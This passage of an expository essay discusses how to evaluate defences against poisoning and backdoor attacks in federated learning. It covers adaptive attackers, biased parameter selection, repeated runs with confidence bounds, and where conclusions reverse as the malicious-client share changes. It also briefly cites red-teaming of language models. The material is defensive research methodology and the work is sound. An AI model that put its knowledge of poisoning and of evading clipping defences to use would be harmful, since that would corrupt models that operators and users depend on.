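
Even a small simulation can represent rare attackers if researchers make each selected client malicious with probability $M/100$ instead of fixing the attackers in advance.

### Attacking the defence and repeating the test

Arp and colleagues recommend assuming, in most cases, an adaptive attacker who looks for weaknesses in the particular system. They also recommend giving the attacker full knowledge of the system where possible. In a test meant for a deployed system, this attacker should still obey the system's limits, such as the deadline for sending an update. Otherwise, an attack could succeed in the test only because the researchers gave it time that a phone wouldn't have.

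Researchers should choose a defence's settings before the final test. In Sun and colleagues' digit experiment, norm bounding stopped the backdoor only when the limit was tight enough. Someone who picked the limit after seeing those results could report a complete success, but an operator has to choose it without knowing which attack will come. Arp and colleagues call the mistake of choosing settings from test results "biased parameter selection".

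A failed search for a better attack is stronger evidence if readers know how hard the researchers looked. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do. An automated search against an aggregation rule could likewise miss an attack that an expert would find. Researchers should therefore state how many attacks they tried, how much computing time they used and whether anyone attacked the defence by hand.

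Chen and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's effectiveness and stability together with the loss in ordinary accuracy it causes. Researchers should also repeat the whole run, especially when attackers are rare. With $M=0.01$, 50 clients per round and 500 rounds, a run contains 2.5 malicious updates on average, and about 8% of runs contain none, so a single run could make a dangerous attack look harmless.

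If an attack fails in all of $k$ independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

If an attack fails in all of five independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 45%. If it fails in all of 30, the limit falls to 9.5%. That many runs may be affordable for a keyboard model but not for the largest language models, because one training run can cost millions of dollars, as Rando and colleagues point out. Researchers then have to use smaller models and check whether the result changes with size.

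Side effects should be measured in ways that fit the system's purpose. In the malware experiment by Arp and colleagues, changing the source of the malicious apps lowered overall accuracy only from 99.4% to 98%, but the share of malware caught fell by nearly 12 percentage points. Overall accuracy changed little because most of the apps were harmless. An average across hospitals can similarly hide a drop at one of them, so a consortium should also look at each hospital's accuracy.

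### Finding where the conclusion reverses

An evaluation is most useful to other operators if it identifies when its conclusion stops being true. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm bounding mostly kept losses below one point with 1% malicious clients, but attacks became effective at around 10%. An operator of a similar system who expects at most 0.1% has at least a tenfold margin. The 20 hospitals, at 5%, fall between the two results, so they couldn't rely on either even if their system were otherwise the same.

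Researchers could narrow this gap by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half in which the conclusion changes. Testing four more values of $M$ would reduce a gap of nine percentage points to about half a point. This works only if damage rises steadily with $M$. It often didn't in the backdoor experiments by Chen and colleagues, and in such cases researchers should test values across the whole range.

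The conclusion may also reverse when another condition changes, such as the number of rounds or the share of malicious phones that can evade clipping. For norm bounding on phones, that share may matter more than $M$, because one malicious phone that evades clipping could do more harm than a thousand whose updates stay within the limit.

### Does realism date too quickly?

One objection to evaluations tied to today's systems is that they soon go out of date, and there is good evidence for this. Between 2019 and 2026, Google made its rounds much larger, required clipping for new keyboard models and moved some training off the phones. Official guidance also changes quickly. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) published one edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and the next followed in March 2025.

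Rando and colleagues note that companies often change commercial language models without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test on the same system. For scientific work, they prefer narrow, well-defined problems, such as whether an attacker can fool an image classifier by changing each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255. A defence that fails this test will also fail against real attackers, who can make larger changes, but passing doesn't show that a defence is secure. Because the problem stays the same, researchers can compare methods over many years.

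The objection applies mainly to studies that test one supposedly realistic setting. A study that reports damage only at $M=0.1$ loses much of its value once that percentage is wrong, but if it covers a range of $M$ and $n$, an operator can look up the damage at the new values. The description of the deployment still goes out of date, but replacing it takes much less work than repeating the experiments.

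Some changes require new experiments. When Google moved training into protected hardware, clients could no longer forge updates, but false data became more likely to reach the model. Results for forged updates, however wide their range, would not have predicted the effect of that false data. A fixed benchmark has the same weakness, because researchers could keep comparing defences against forged updates long after clients had stopped sending them.
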